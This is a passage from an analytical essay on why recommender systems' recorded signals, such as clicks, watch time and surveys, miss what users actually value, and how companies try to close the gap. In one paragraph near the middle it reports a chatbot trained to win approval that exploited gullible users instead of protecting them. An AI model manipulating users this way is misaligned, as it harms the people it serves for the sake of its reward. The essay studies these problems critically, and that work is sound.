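Smith makes much the same distinction. Every model fails to match the world in countless ways, and the one at Thule caused trouble because it failed in a way that mattered. Smith adds that thinking and computation have to be partial to work, because nobody could act if they had to take everything into account.

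The consequences of errors also matter. Agre describes a public display that used a camera to detect when passers-by turned their heads towards it, and treated a glance as a sign of interest in the topic on the screen. This was a crude proxy, but a wrong guess did little harm. Problems arose when people realised that their head movements affected the display and wanted to control it. Agre concludes that rough proxies for what people mean are reasonable when errors have slight consequences, but become a problem once the system's choices matter to people.

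The second step, about literal representations, also has exceptions. "Category = drama" is literal and gives little information, but a streaming service also has to store the film to show it, including the dialogue. Software that learned from soundtracks could learn much of the taste of the viewer who likes films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, even if nobody had added a country column. It might recommend some Argentine films by mistake, but it would do far better than chance. In this case the computer already stores the missing information, but the designers haven't used it.

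Zobel and colleagues write that an algorithm can use only the features that people have specified. A project described by Christian (2025) in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* suggests that this claim is too strong. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They couldn't easily write a formula for a good backflip or demonstrate one with a joystick, but people could watch two short clips and say which looked closer to a backflip. After a few hundred such comparisons, made over about an hour, the robot could do it. Software can therefore learn about a quality that nobody has put into words or numbers, as long as people's responses contain information about it.

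The argument jumps again from "may" in the fourth step to "inevitable" in the fifth. Zobel and colleagues' reason is that among a large number of users some will be unusual. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that many users are affected. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has tastes that depend on something outside the records, and that a service has 100,000 users. The chance that none of them is such a person is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A mismatch somewhere is almost certain, yet on average it affects only ten people.

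Zobel and colleagues warn that a gap in representation could lead to unnoticed failure "of unbounded magnitude". But we can't infer the gap's usual size from an argument that some gap must exist, and the size will differ from one activity to another. Smith borrows the term "systematic domains" for areas in which people have already clearly defined the relevant objects and relationships, such as warehouse inventories. Conflict negotiations are at the other extreme. Phone companies can model their lines and the number of calls, but not what people say to each other. On this scale, whether a person enjoyed a film seems closer to what people say on the phone than to the phone lines.

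### Two people who leave the same record

The sixth step, that a system can't discover its own failure, is true when stated precisely. Suppose a search engine records only clicks and can show either a one-line answer or a detailed paragraph above its results. One person is satisfied only by the short answers and another only by the detailed ones. Neither ever clicks, whatever the engine shows.

At the first search, the engine has no information about either person, so it has the same chance of showing each of them the short answer. Both then leave the same record, so the chances are still the same at the second search and every search after that. If the engine shows the short answer in a share *q* of searches on average, it satisfies the first person in a share *q* of searches and the second in a share 1 − *q*. These shares add up to 1, so at least one of the two people gets a satisfying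 answer no more than half the time. If both kinds of people are equally common, the average share of satisfying answers is exactly one half for every algorithm, including one that chooses at random.

If two kinds of user produce the same records with the same probabilities, whatever the system does, then no algorithm can tell them apart, however long it runs. If they also need different things, the system will fail at least one of them.

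When the simulated viewer clicks down the list, the point where the clicks stop reveals the favourite category, so this is not such a case. A program that tested its own assumptions could detect this automatically, because the clicks would be unlikely to stop so regularly if the viewer judged each film separately. The simulations therefore don't show that every program would miss the failure.

If two people want different things but leave identical records, a system needs another source of feedback to tell them apart, and even an unreliable source can be enough if it provides many replies. Suppose the search engine occasionally asks people whether they would have preferred a longer answer. Some will press the wrong button or answer without thinking, so perhaps only 60% of replies are correct. If the errors are independent, the majority of 65 replies from one person will be right about 95%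 of the time, though few people would answer the same question 65 times.

Zobel and colleagues acknowledge a similar condition when they compare their work with research on people who deliberately train a system. Those people can see that the system is doing badly and correct it. The simulated film viewers may not know that the service is learning from them, and they can communicate with it only by clicking. Many real products work the same way, but that is a design decision.

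For any fixed set of records, we can imagine two people who differ only in something the records leave out. This doesn't mean that there are two people whom no record could ever distinguish. That would require a difference in satisfaction that never affected anything either of them did or said. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents comes closest to this stronger claim, since it describes explanations that no behaviour can separate. But it applies just as much to a person watching another person as to a computer.

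### Is computation the cause?

Some of the loss happens before anyone uses a computer. In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, Malik (2020) argues that researchers who choose to study people with numbers have to work with proxies for the things they are interested in, and give up the ability to describe what events mean to people. Later decisions, such as using probability models or aiming to predict instead of explain, add their own limitations and can't restore what the numbers left out.

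Malik illustrates this with a passage by the researcher Michael Quinn Patton about the birth of a granddaughter. The hospital recorded the baby's weight, health, time of birth and name, but not why her parents had chosen the name or what her birth meant to the family. A nurse filling in a paper form would have left out the same things.

In Malik's view, these limitations come from using machine learning alone, and they are "more a cultural problem" among its practitioners than intrinsic to the method. The remedy is to combine it with other methods, including interviews and observation. A researcher who spent a few evenings with the viewer who likes Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films would probably notice what the films had in common. Malik warns that this is difficult because it needs either people trained in several methods or collaborators who may understand the world very differently.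 Interviews are also limited in what they can do for a service with millions of users, because once researchers have found the missing column, engineers still have to turn it into data before the service can use it for everyone.

Written agreements have the same weakness as databases. Smith imagines a contract to supply a refrigerator, which might require a temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a power use below 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer also expects that the refrigerator won't fling out projectiles when somebody opens the door, but would hardly think to write this down. The contract also wouldn't mention a customer who puts a switched-on toaster inside and complains about the temperature. Contracts work because people use common sense to interpret them.

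In a 2018 paper, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every circumstance. They point out that people manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. If the comparison is right, computers don't create the gap, but a program pursuing a written objective may have nothing to supply what the objective leaves out.

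Proxies also fail outside computing and contracts. In a 2023 article on what they call proxy failure, John and colleagues find a common pattern in schools that teach to the test, the brain's reward signals and the evolution of the peacock's tail. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy worse. This explains why proxies deteriorate under pressure, as described in the previous section, but not why they were imperfect to begin with.

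People, too, have to judge what others want from outward signs. Christian describes experiments in which children as young as eighteen months saw an adult reaching for something and handed it over without being asked. Adults also design bad rewards. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and found that she was making him drink a lot of water. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again.

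Christian notes that developers at Netflix know a great deal about what people click and how long they watch, but much less about whether a late-night binge was good for them. A flatmate who only heard the television through the wall would know no more about that than the developers do. Smith similarly writes that the limits of models restrict people and computers alike. A person with only seconds to decide whether to launch missiles should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer with the same decision and the same time limit.

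Computers can still make the gap more harmful. A shop assistant who misunderstands a customer gives one person bad advice, while a faulty ranking rule may affect millions of people before anyone notices. Software can also optimise a proxy much further than most people would.

In the 1980s, critics complained that artificial intelligence worked with symbols that had no connection to the world. Blackwell, in *Interacting with an Inferred World*, accepts that this complaint doesn't apply to systems that learn from data collected in the real world, but worries that they reduce a person to a "machine-like source of interaction data". In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person. Blackwell asks what it would mean if the judge failed because the person had become too much like a computer. Records and behaviour would then match more closely, as in Agre's library, but partly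 because the person had been reduced.

### Noticing what nobody asked about

At Thule, people caught the system's mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, international tension was fairly low, and the warning system was new, so the people who met to assess the threat thought an attack was very unlikely. None of these facts came from the radar, and the designers had not needed to list them in advance as things to check.

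Unlike the systems that Zobel and colleagues describe, people can change what they pay attention to partway through an interaction. A friend who recommends a film may notice that you look disappointed, ask why, and learn that you can't stand dubbed voices. In the terms used above, the friend's φ isn't fixed. Suchman argues that people understand each other largely by detecting and repairing misunderstandings in exchanges like this. The film service in the simulation only ever receives clicks.

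The advantage has limits. Smith writes that people learn from acting on a mistaken model only if they can perceive the result, judge it, revise their ideas and survive the mistake. Even then they may go wrong. A friend can mistake politeness for enthusiasm, and Gans went wrong with his daughter even though he presumably knew her well. The staff of a large service rarely meet the people who use it, so they often have only the software's charts to apply their common sense to.

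Current language models weaken the contrast considerably. Smith wrote in 1985 that computer programs had no common sense. A language model today can identify noise and structural strength as missing from a refrigerator contract without being given a list of what buyers expect. It can generate a question about what a viewer's favourite films have in common, and take account of the guest's last bus if the viewer mentions it. What is relevant can emerge during the conversation, as Dourish says it does between people. With access to that day's news, a model could also have flagged the doubt about Khrushchev.

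Agre predicted in 2001 that software for meetings would fail annoyingly if it had to guess when a meeting had started or when people had moved to the next item. Participants settle these things among themselves, often without announcing them. A model that can follow what they say has far better evidence than a sensor that counts the people in the room. It may still mistake small talk for the meeting, as a person who arrives late may.

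But a language model can use only the information it receives. If someone closes an app in irritation and types nothing, the model has no more evidence of the irritation than any other software. Even the language model that Wang and colleagues trained to interpret search behaviour left most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. Common sense helps a model choose among explanations for what a user did, but it can't always supply the fact needed to decide between them.

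A model may also detect what someone needs without acting on it, because training rewards something else. The chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained used information about gullible users to win their approval rather than to protect them. Its objective was as narrow as before, even though it represented users in more detail. Language models have so far improved systems' features much more than their proxies.

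What a model learns in conversation also has to reach someone who can act on it. A viewer might explain to a chatbot why the film recommendations are poor, but if the company judges the chatbot by conversation length, it will count a long conversation as a success even when the viewer spent it complaining.

### What "intrinsic" could mean

Any fixed record leaves something out, but this is also true of paper ledgers, contracts and human memory. The argument therefore does little to show that the gap is intrinsic in the sense of following logically from what computation is. It also doesn't show that what is missing affects anyone's satisfaction. Showing that requires examining a particular record and the purpose it is used for.

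"Intrinsic" could also mean that nobody will close the gap in practice. People won't answer endless questions, many would object to being watched more closely, and some consequences appear only years later. This claim is plausible for most of the products in the earlier sections, but the evidence comes mainly from the studies of those products, not from the six steps. The practical gap may also be small in some places. For example, a library can track its loans almost perfectly, even though it doesn't know whether its readers enjoyed the books.

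The argument works best as a claim about particular designs. Once designers have decided what a system records and how it interprets those records, it may be unable to detect some failures, as with the two searchers who never click.

Zobel and colleagues say that developers who correct one omission will still leave others. But a service that varies its lists and sometimes asks viewers what they enjoyed can judge their satisfaction much better than one that only counts clicks, even though both have incomplete records. Designers can find out which failures a system could miss by asking when a satisfied person and a dissatisfied person would leave the same record.

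## How far can better measures narrow the gap?

When satisfied and dissatisfied people leave the same record, a company can start recording something else. YouTube has done this several times. In 2008, according to YouTube's account, its system ranked videos by popularity. By 2011 the company had learned that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

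In 2012 YouTube added watch time, which separates the two kinds of video because the fan closes the talk within seconds. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company kept the change. But people also watch videos they later regret, and the employee who wrote the account admits to staying up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Fortune (2019) reports that the company changed to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016 and describes a later metric called "quality watch time".

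### Predicting the answers people didn't give

Few people answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which works out to at most one answer per 10,000 views. Companies therefore train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's.

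*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with academics and staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Such a model can still be useful. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the video with the highest prediction out of 100 will on average be rated half a standard deviation above a typical one, compared with 2.5 standard deviations for a perfect predictor.

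Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, survey respondents agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%.

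More than a third of the model's positive predictions are still wrong. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of engagement, so it partly learns a better way to weigh the old signals. If two viewers have identical inputs, it predicts the same answer for both, even if they think differently of the video.

Kuaishou's gains were smaller. In a week-long test of a system trained on its questionnaires, satisfied answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9% and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7 to 1.1%. Both companies judged their systems partly by the question they had trained them on, which is an easier test than a different question would have been. Kuaishou's team also validated its questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video. This is some evidence that the answers are valid, but Kuaishou collected them because they were meant to be more accurate than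 engagement, and agreement with engagement can't show that they are.

### Who answers, and how

People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts of their conversations with a company. The model's predictions averaged 3.62 for the 537 conversations with a survey response and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. The lower figure is less certain, because nobody can check the model against ratings that customers never gave.

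Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains. In an invented example, a company shows an old design to 1,000 people and a new one to another 1,000, then surveys both groups. Half of the first group are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied people both respond at a rate of 10%, so the survey correctly reports 50%. In the second group, only 400 people are satisfied, and 10% of them respond, but the new design annoys the other 600 so much that only 5% of them do. The company gets 40 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that satisfaction has risen to 57% when it has actually fallen to 40%.

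The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. *USM* (2024) corrects its survey models in a similar way and reports that the rate of inappropriate content, as measured by surveys, fell by 3.53% in online tests. Weighting can correct only for differences the company has recorded, such as age, country or how often someone uses the app, so it can't help if two people match on all of these and only the irritated one closes the survey without answering.

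People also answer carelessly. In a survey about remote meetings, *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) found that removing answers given in under four seconds cut the share of people who gave top marks on both questions by 14 percentage points. As the survey continued, high ratings became more common and fewer people responded, perhaps because they were tired of it. Mood presumably matters too, since someone who has just had bad news may give a low rating to a video they would normally enjoy. Averaging over many people removes most of this error, unless a product reaches people mainly when they are tired or upset.

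The wording of a survey can also change its results. Participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. They also found it hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which give people more ways to distinguish among videos they like.

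Companies then usually average the ratings, but *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) points out that ratings show only an order, not how much better one score is than the next. Suppose one video gets two 3s and another gets a 2 and a 5. The second has the higher average, but if people see the step from 2 to 3 as much larger than the other steps, the first may be the better choice.

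Surveys about a whole product avoid some of these problems, but they rarely detect the effect of a single change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 answers in each group, which means asking nearly two million people per group if 2% respond. An internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people, run after the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

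### Treating value as a hidden variable

When psychologists measure things they can't observe directly, such as depression or intelligence, they establish construct validity by gathering several kinds of evidence that a measure captures its concept. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, by Milli, Belli and Hardt, applies this approach to recommender systems. Under this approach, designers should check whether the recorded behaviour is enough to capture the concept and whether people act for the reasons the designers assume. Twitter users, for example, sometimes "like" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. The measure should also agree with outside evidence such as surveys, and if more people complain or leave after a company starts using it, the company should revise it.

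The paper's own method treats value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the person values an item and 0 if they don't. It aims to estimate P(*V* = 1 | behaviour), the probability that someone values an item given everything they did with it. To do this, the designers choose one signal they trust, called the anchor. For notifications on Twitter, the team chose the "See less often" button and assumed nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

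The following numbers are invented, and the model is simpler than Twitter's. Suppose a company sends 10,000 notifications and assumes that people value half of them. People press "See less often" on 200. By assumption, all 200 are among the 5,000 that people don't value, so the chance of a press on such a notification is 4%. If this chance is the same whatever else the person did, then

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(press | behaviour) ÷ 0.04

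and each press stands for 25 unvalued notifications.

| Behaviour | Notifications | Presses | Implied number not valued | Implied share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 4,000 | 64 | 1,600 | 60% |
| Reply | 1,000 | 8 | 200 | 80% |
| Repost | 500 | 2 | 50 | 90% |

The company never has to decide how many clicks a repost is worth. If its starting assumption of one half is wrong, the percentages change but stay in the same order.

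The results can be badly wrong if the anchor depends on something besides value. Suppose people are more likely to press the button after a click, because they have now read the tweet, and the 4,000 clicks come with 96 presses instead of 64. The formula then implies that people valued only 40% of the tweets they clicked on, even if the true figure is still 60%. The Twitter team ran into this problem when their model ignored the link between clicking and pressing. The model gave a clicked notification a 32% chance of being valued, below the 50% they had started from. Including the link raised the estimate to 65%.

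Anger causes a more serious problem. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 replies come from people who hate the tweet but want to argue, and so almost never press "See less often". The log could still contain eight presses. The method would then estimate that people valued 80% of the tweets they replied to, when they valued only 40%, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The actual Twitter model gave a reply a 93% chance of indicating value, higher than a click on a link (84%). That looks doubtful given the later evidence about replies on X, although the model covered notifications and not the main feed. The team checked the estimates against their own expectations but not against surveys. They also needed rough assumptions to fit the model, including that people valued none of the notifications sent at random. The method replaces many arbitrary weights with a few explicit assumptions,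 which are easier to question but can still be false.

### Separating a title from its place on the page

Part of the error in engagement comes from the recommender, since people watch more of whatever it shows them. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix corrects for this. Netflix adds some randomness to some of its recommendations and logs the probability of each choice. Analysts can then weight each observation by 1 divided by that probability.

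Suppose a service shows a row of films to half of 1,000 fans and to 5% of 1,000 other people. Of the 500 fans who see it, 200 watch something, as do 5 of the 50 others, so the raw rate is 205 out of 550, or 37%. With the weights, each fan who saw the row counts twice and each of the others who saw it counts 20 times. This gives 500 out of 2,000, or 25%, which is the rate to expect if everyone saw the row.

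Guo and colleagues then ask how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender put its next choice there instead. For systems with several stages, they divide the answer into two parts:

incremental value = value added when the item is eligible × probability that it is eligible

A documentary that adds a lot for a small audience can therefore score well on the first part even if its total is low. The team compared its estimates for rows with the results of 11 experiments in which Netflix had removed rows, and the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in those results. In another case, a sudden dip in one item's score led engineers to an error in the training labels.

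This is strong evidence that Netflix can separate the appeal of a row from the effect of its position. But the outcome being measured is still engagement. If people watch a series out of habit and regret it, the corrected figure will reflect how much they watch more accurately, but it won't capture their regret.

### Waiting to see who comes back

Arpit Agarwal, Nicolas Usunier and colleagues proposed using return visits to infer value in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They assume that the pull of instant gratification fades quickly after a visit, while the effect of real value lasts. In simplified form:

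rate of return = usual rate + *G* × (fast decay) + *U* × (slow decay)

where *G* is the gratification from the last visit and *U* is its value. Suppose the first effect halves every day and the second every 20 days. A gripping video has *G* = 1 and *U* = 0.1, while a useful one has *G* = 0.2 and *U* = 0.3. After one day, the gripping video adds 0.60 to the daily rate of return and the useful one adds 0.39. After a week, the figures are 0.09 and 0.24. The timing of visits can therefore reveal what their number the next day hides.

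The researchers prove that enough data can separate the two effects if the model is right, and test the method on simulated data. But a slow decay may indicate habit instead of value, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in their smartphone experiment that the effects of using an app less persisted for weeks. Interest may also fade during long sessions. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes this in its model, where a recommender can do better in the long run by sometimes suggesting a break.

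Companies often can't wait weeks for results. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a survey question that predicts whether people will return to a Meta platform. They asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to come back for similar posts, and collected 63,708 answers. Adding these answers to a model that already used people's past behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%. Asking "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve the prediction.

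If a person's judgement that a video was worth their time doesn't help predict whether they come back the next day, the question about time may be a poor one, or next-day return may be a poor measure of that judgement. The second explanation fits the model of gratification and value, in which gratification counts most on the next day.

Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to their new question to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, which suggests a better experience. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Retention tends to change slowly elsewhere too. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that about two months of improvements to Netflix's algorithm raised the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%.

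### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

A short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome is called a surrogate. The best-known warning about relying on one comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Many prescribed the drugs for that reason.

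The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned the drugs or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. When a treatment improves a measure that predicts the outcome but makes the outcome worse, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

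It can happen because a treatment may affect the outcome in more than one way:

effect on outcome = (change in surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + effect by other routes

The drugs reduced the extra beats but could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. The association between extra beats and death was real, but it came from patients who weren't taking these drugs. Similarly, a badge for using a video app 30 days in a row would increase daily visits but might make the app feel like a chore.

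Researchers can reduce the risk by combining several surrogates, so that a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without changing any of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues did this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) with data from a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the programme affects later employment only through early employment. The researchers could check their estimate because they already had nine years of data, which companies rarely have for a new product.

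Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a randomly chosen group had feeds that gave less weight to the quality of posts. After a month, these people were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a normal test would have favoured the worse feed.

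### Letting people decide

A company can also rely less on its estimates by giving people direct control. Buttons such as "show less" and "block" let people correct a recommender without waiting for it to interpret their behaviour. Meta says that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. A system that recorded only likes would misjudge what these people want.

On most platforms that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, only a few percent of people use such controls, leaving aside the option to follow accounts. The default setting matters much more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on their posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the number by default, 35% left it hidden. A company therefore can't treat an unused control as evidence that people are satisfied.

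Feedback buttons can help everyone even when they are rarely pressed. In 2022, Facebook used presses of the "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike, and factored these predictions into its ranking. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. People can abuse such buttons, for example by reporting opponents' posts in large numbers, so some platforms limit how much each person's reports count.

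People can express more by typing a request than by pressing a button. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a way to control recommender systems in natural language, which would suit the viewer who likes films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. But workshop participants doubted that many people would write full sentences when so few use a simple menu.

A system could ask people when it is unsure instead of waiting for them to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a general argument for this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a music service estimates that a new playlist has a 60% chance of being worth 4 to a listener and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Playing it without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the service asks first and the listener turns the playlist down whenever it would be bad for them, the average is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

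Asking is still better here as long as people choose wrongly less than 45% of the time and answering is little trouble for them. If the service were certain that the playlist was good, it would have no reason to ask, so its uncertainty has to cover the right things. The simulated film service allowed for uncertainty about which categories its viewer liked, but not about whether a click meant liking, so it would never have asked what a click meant.

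### Recommending less

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, suggest that a system should sometimes make a safer recommendation or none at all. They consider outings, where a bad suggestion costs time and money that people can't get back. The net utility of an outing is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of travelling to it. Their first rule allows a recommendation only if

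P(net utility ≥ 0) ≥ α

where α is a threshold the designers choose. Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected net utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, while a nearby café has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow bell curves, the chance of a worthwhile trip is 69% for the restaurant and 95% for the café. With α at 80%, the system can recommend only the café, although the restaurant is slightly better on average. With α at 97%, it would recommend neither and let the person choose.

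The second rule limits expected regret, meaning how much better off the person would have been with another choice. Uğurel and Yabe describe this as a comparison with what the person would have found unaided, but their formula compares against the best of all available activities. This is a much stricter standard, because few people would find the best restaurant in a city by themselves. A system that followed the formula might fail to recommend a good restaurant because a better one probably exists.

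Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers, since nobody can observe how someone's evening would have gone without the recommendation. Both rules require an estimate of the person's utility and of how uncertain that estimate is. If a system treats clicks as enjoyment and assigns too little uncertainty to that estimate, it will satisfy the rules and still recommend the wrong thing. The rules protect people best when the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

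Something similar already works in practice. Bakhshi and colleagues' system promotes a video only when the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, demotes it only when the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged. It is less clear what a video service should do when it has no good recommendation. Showing nothing might be best for someone who should be asleep, but the company would lose viewing time.

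### When is an imperfect measure good enough?

YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals. But retention and surveys are also proxies for satisfaction. Retention is still a form of engagement, and for most videos the ranking system uses only a prediction of the survey answer, based largely on behaviour.

Even with a perfect measure of satisfaction, someone would still have to decide when accuracy should take priority. YouTube notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that the company doesn't want to recommend it. For news and similar topics, ratings by trained evaluators can override what viewers say they like.

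A company can make a good decision without reaching the end of the chain if it asks how large an error would reverse the decision, then looks for signs of an error that large. Suppose a new ranking raises the share of satisfied survey answers from 60% to 63%. If nobody's satisfaction had changed, dissatisfied people would have had to become about 12% less likely to respond. The total number of answers would then have fallen by about 5%, unless satisfied people had also become more willing to respond. If the number of answers hasn't changed, the improvement is probably real.

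This check works for a single comparison, but repeated optimisation may find videos that get good ratings for the wrong reasons. A company can guard against this by keeping some questions out of training and using them only to check results. For example, it could ask a few hundred people each month which of last week's videos they were glad to have watched. If they are glad about a smaller share of the videos while the predicted ratings keep rising, the predictions are no longer good enough.
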